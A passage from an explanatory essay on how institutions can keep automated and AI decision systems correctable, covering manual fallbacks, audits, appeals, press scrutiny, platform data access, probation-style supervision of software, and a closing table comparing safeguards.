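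Stopping a system is only practical if people can do its work in the meantime. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off software that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that Covid-19 had changed what a fever was likely to mean, and the software was producing false alarms. A separate study of 24 American hospitals found that the share of patients who triggered sepsis alerts rose from 9% to 21% as the pandemic began. The Michigan hospital could switch off its software because doctors and nurses still knew how to look for sepsis themselves.

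Those skills may fade if people rarely use them. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before they started using AI and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

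One remedy is to have staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI system's answer. If the system saves 20 minutes on each of 10,000 cases, handling 500 of them manually gives up about 167 hours, or 5% of the time saved. Staff stay in practice, and the institution can regularly compare their decisions with the system's.

Even a software fallback needs testing. In August 2012, a faulty update at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, led one of eight servers to run old code that placed millions of unwanted orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven, which then started running the old code too. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Some decisions can't be undone by any fallback, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that the only protection against irreversible harm is to prevent the system from taking the action. By that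 reasoning, an agency might let software suspend a payment pending review but never evict a family.

### Correction from outside

People outside an institution may notice a change that its own staff miss or would rather not report. Appeals are a direct way to hear from them, but after Robodebt no agency should take a low number of successful appeals as proof that its decisions are accurate. It would learn more by treating each successful appeal as a sign of a possible fault in the rule. If a tribunal cancels a debt because the software misread irregular earnings, staff could look for the same mistake in 50 similar cases that nobody appealed.

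Someone must also be required to respond to warnings. In England and Wales, a coroner who finds that a death reveals a continuing danger must report it to an organisation with the power to act. The organisation has 56 days to reply. It can say that it plans to do nothing, but it can't later claim that nobody told it. Most of these reports are public. A similar duty could apply when a tribunal finds a fault in an automated rule. The burden would be small compared with the harm from repeating the mistake thousands of times.

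Journalists can connect cases that each look like an isolated mistake, as they did in the Dutch benefits scandal. There is some evidence that losing them makes public borrowing more expensive. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy (2020) found that the borrowing costs of American local governments rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points after a local newspaper closed, which would be $50,000 to $110,000 a year on $100 million of debt. Newspapers may close in places that are already in decline, but the researchers' tests suggested that local economic conditions didn't explain the rise. Lenders apparently expected more waste or mismanagement when no reporter was watching. Avoiding the rise would save enough to pay for perhaps one reporter, but the saving goes to taxpayers, while readers and advertisers have to fund the paper.

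The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let approved outside researchers use internal data to study risks to society. The detailed procedure took effect in October 2025. Researchers could use this access to test whether a feed delays certain kinds of news, without the company choosing what they study. They would still need the company to cooperate. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Research also takes months or years, so it is more useful for finding a lasting flaw in a feed than for noticing a regime change as it happens.

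The Act also requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to predict someone's interests). Readers can then see a feed that doesn't depend on their past clicks. But companies may make this option inconvenient. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make its alternative easier to find and to stop switching users back to the feed based on profiling.

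A platform could offer an alternative feed that shows everyone the most popular posts, which would remove personal profiles but make users' information more alike. Users of Facebook's chronological feed didn't become measurably better informed, and turning off X's algorithm didn't reverse opinions among people who already used it. A choice of feed helps people who suspect theirs is misleading them, but many people have no reason to suspect it.

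### Treating machines like junior officials

Someone has to apply these safeguards throughout a system's life. Danzig argues that institutions should supervise learning machines much as they supervise junior officials. Manufacturers normally test a machine before delivery and then treat it as fit for use. A new official also has to pass tests, but then goes through probation, supervision and audits, which can lead to wider responsibilities or dismissal.

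A benefits agency could apply the idea to software that assesses claims:

1. During probation, the software assesses claims but officials decide them without seeing its answers.
2. If it does well, officials start to see its advice. The agency continues to audit a random sample of cases and deliberately plants some mistakes.
3. The software may decide simple claims on its own once it has performed well on artificial regime changes, such as an invented change in the law.
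4. It returns to giving advice after a major update, a real change in the law or a rise in successful appeals.

The third step matters because a good record in calm conditions is weak evidence of how a system will respond to a change. The analogy with officials fails when many agencies use the same software, because a flawed model can repeat the same mistake in every office at once, whereas a bad official harms only the people on her own caseload.

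Danzig expects speed to be the main difficulty, because governments took centuries to develop their methods for supervising officials and have much less time to do the same for AI. He also complains that institutions spend heavily on developing technology, much less on training its users and very little on training the lawyers, auditors and others who will regulate it. Continual reassessment will do little good if the people doing it don't understand the systems they are checking.

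Few institutions could afford every safeguard for every decision, so it makes sense to choose them according to which part of the worry applies.

| Safeguard | Link in the claim it addresses | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift monitoring | The system learns from the past | Staff time to investigate false alarms | Misses changes that don't appear in the inputs |
| Random audits and surveys | The system's decisions shape the new data | Reviewers' time, and losses on test cases | Detects changes in small groups slowly |
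| Different models | Many institutions share the same errors | Building and maintaining more systems | Models may still share training data or copy each other |
| Different triggers for automatic trades | Many institutions act on shared errors together | More complicated rules | Doesn't reveal what has changed |
| Human review | People who could correct the system lose influence | Slower decisions | Reviewers may defer to the system |
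| Trading halts | Many institutions act on shared errors together | Delays justified trades | Investors may rush to sell before a halt |
| Expiry dates | The system learns from the past | Repeated reviews | Renewal can become a formality |
| Manual fallback | People who could correct the system lose their place | Less time saved by AI | Skills fade without practice |
| Appeals and the press | People who could correct the system lose influence | Lawyers, tribunals and reporters | Institutions can ignore individual cases |
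| Researchers' access to platform data | The system's decisions shape the new data | Platforms' compliance work and protecting privacy | Slow, and depends on platforms' cooperation |
| A feed without profiling | The system's decisions shape the new data | Posts may interest users less | Users have to choose it, and it may not be more varied |
| Continual reassessment | The system learns from the past | Skilled supervisors | Software may change faster than reviews can follow |
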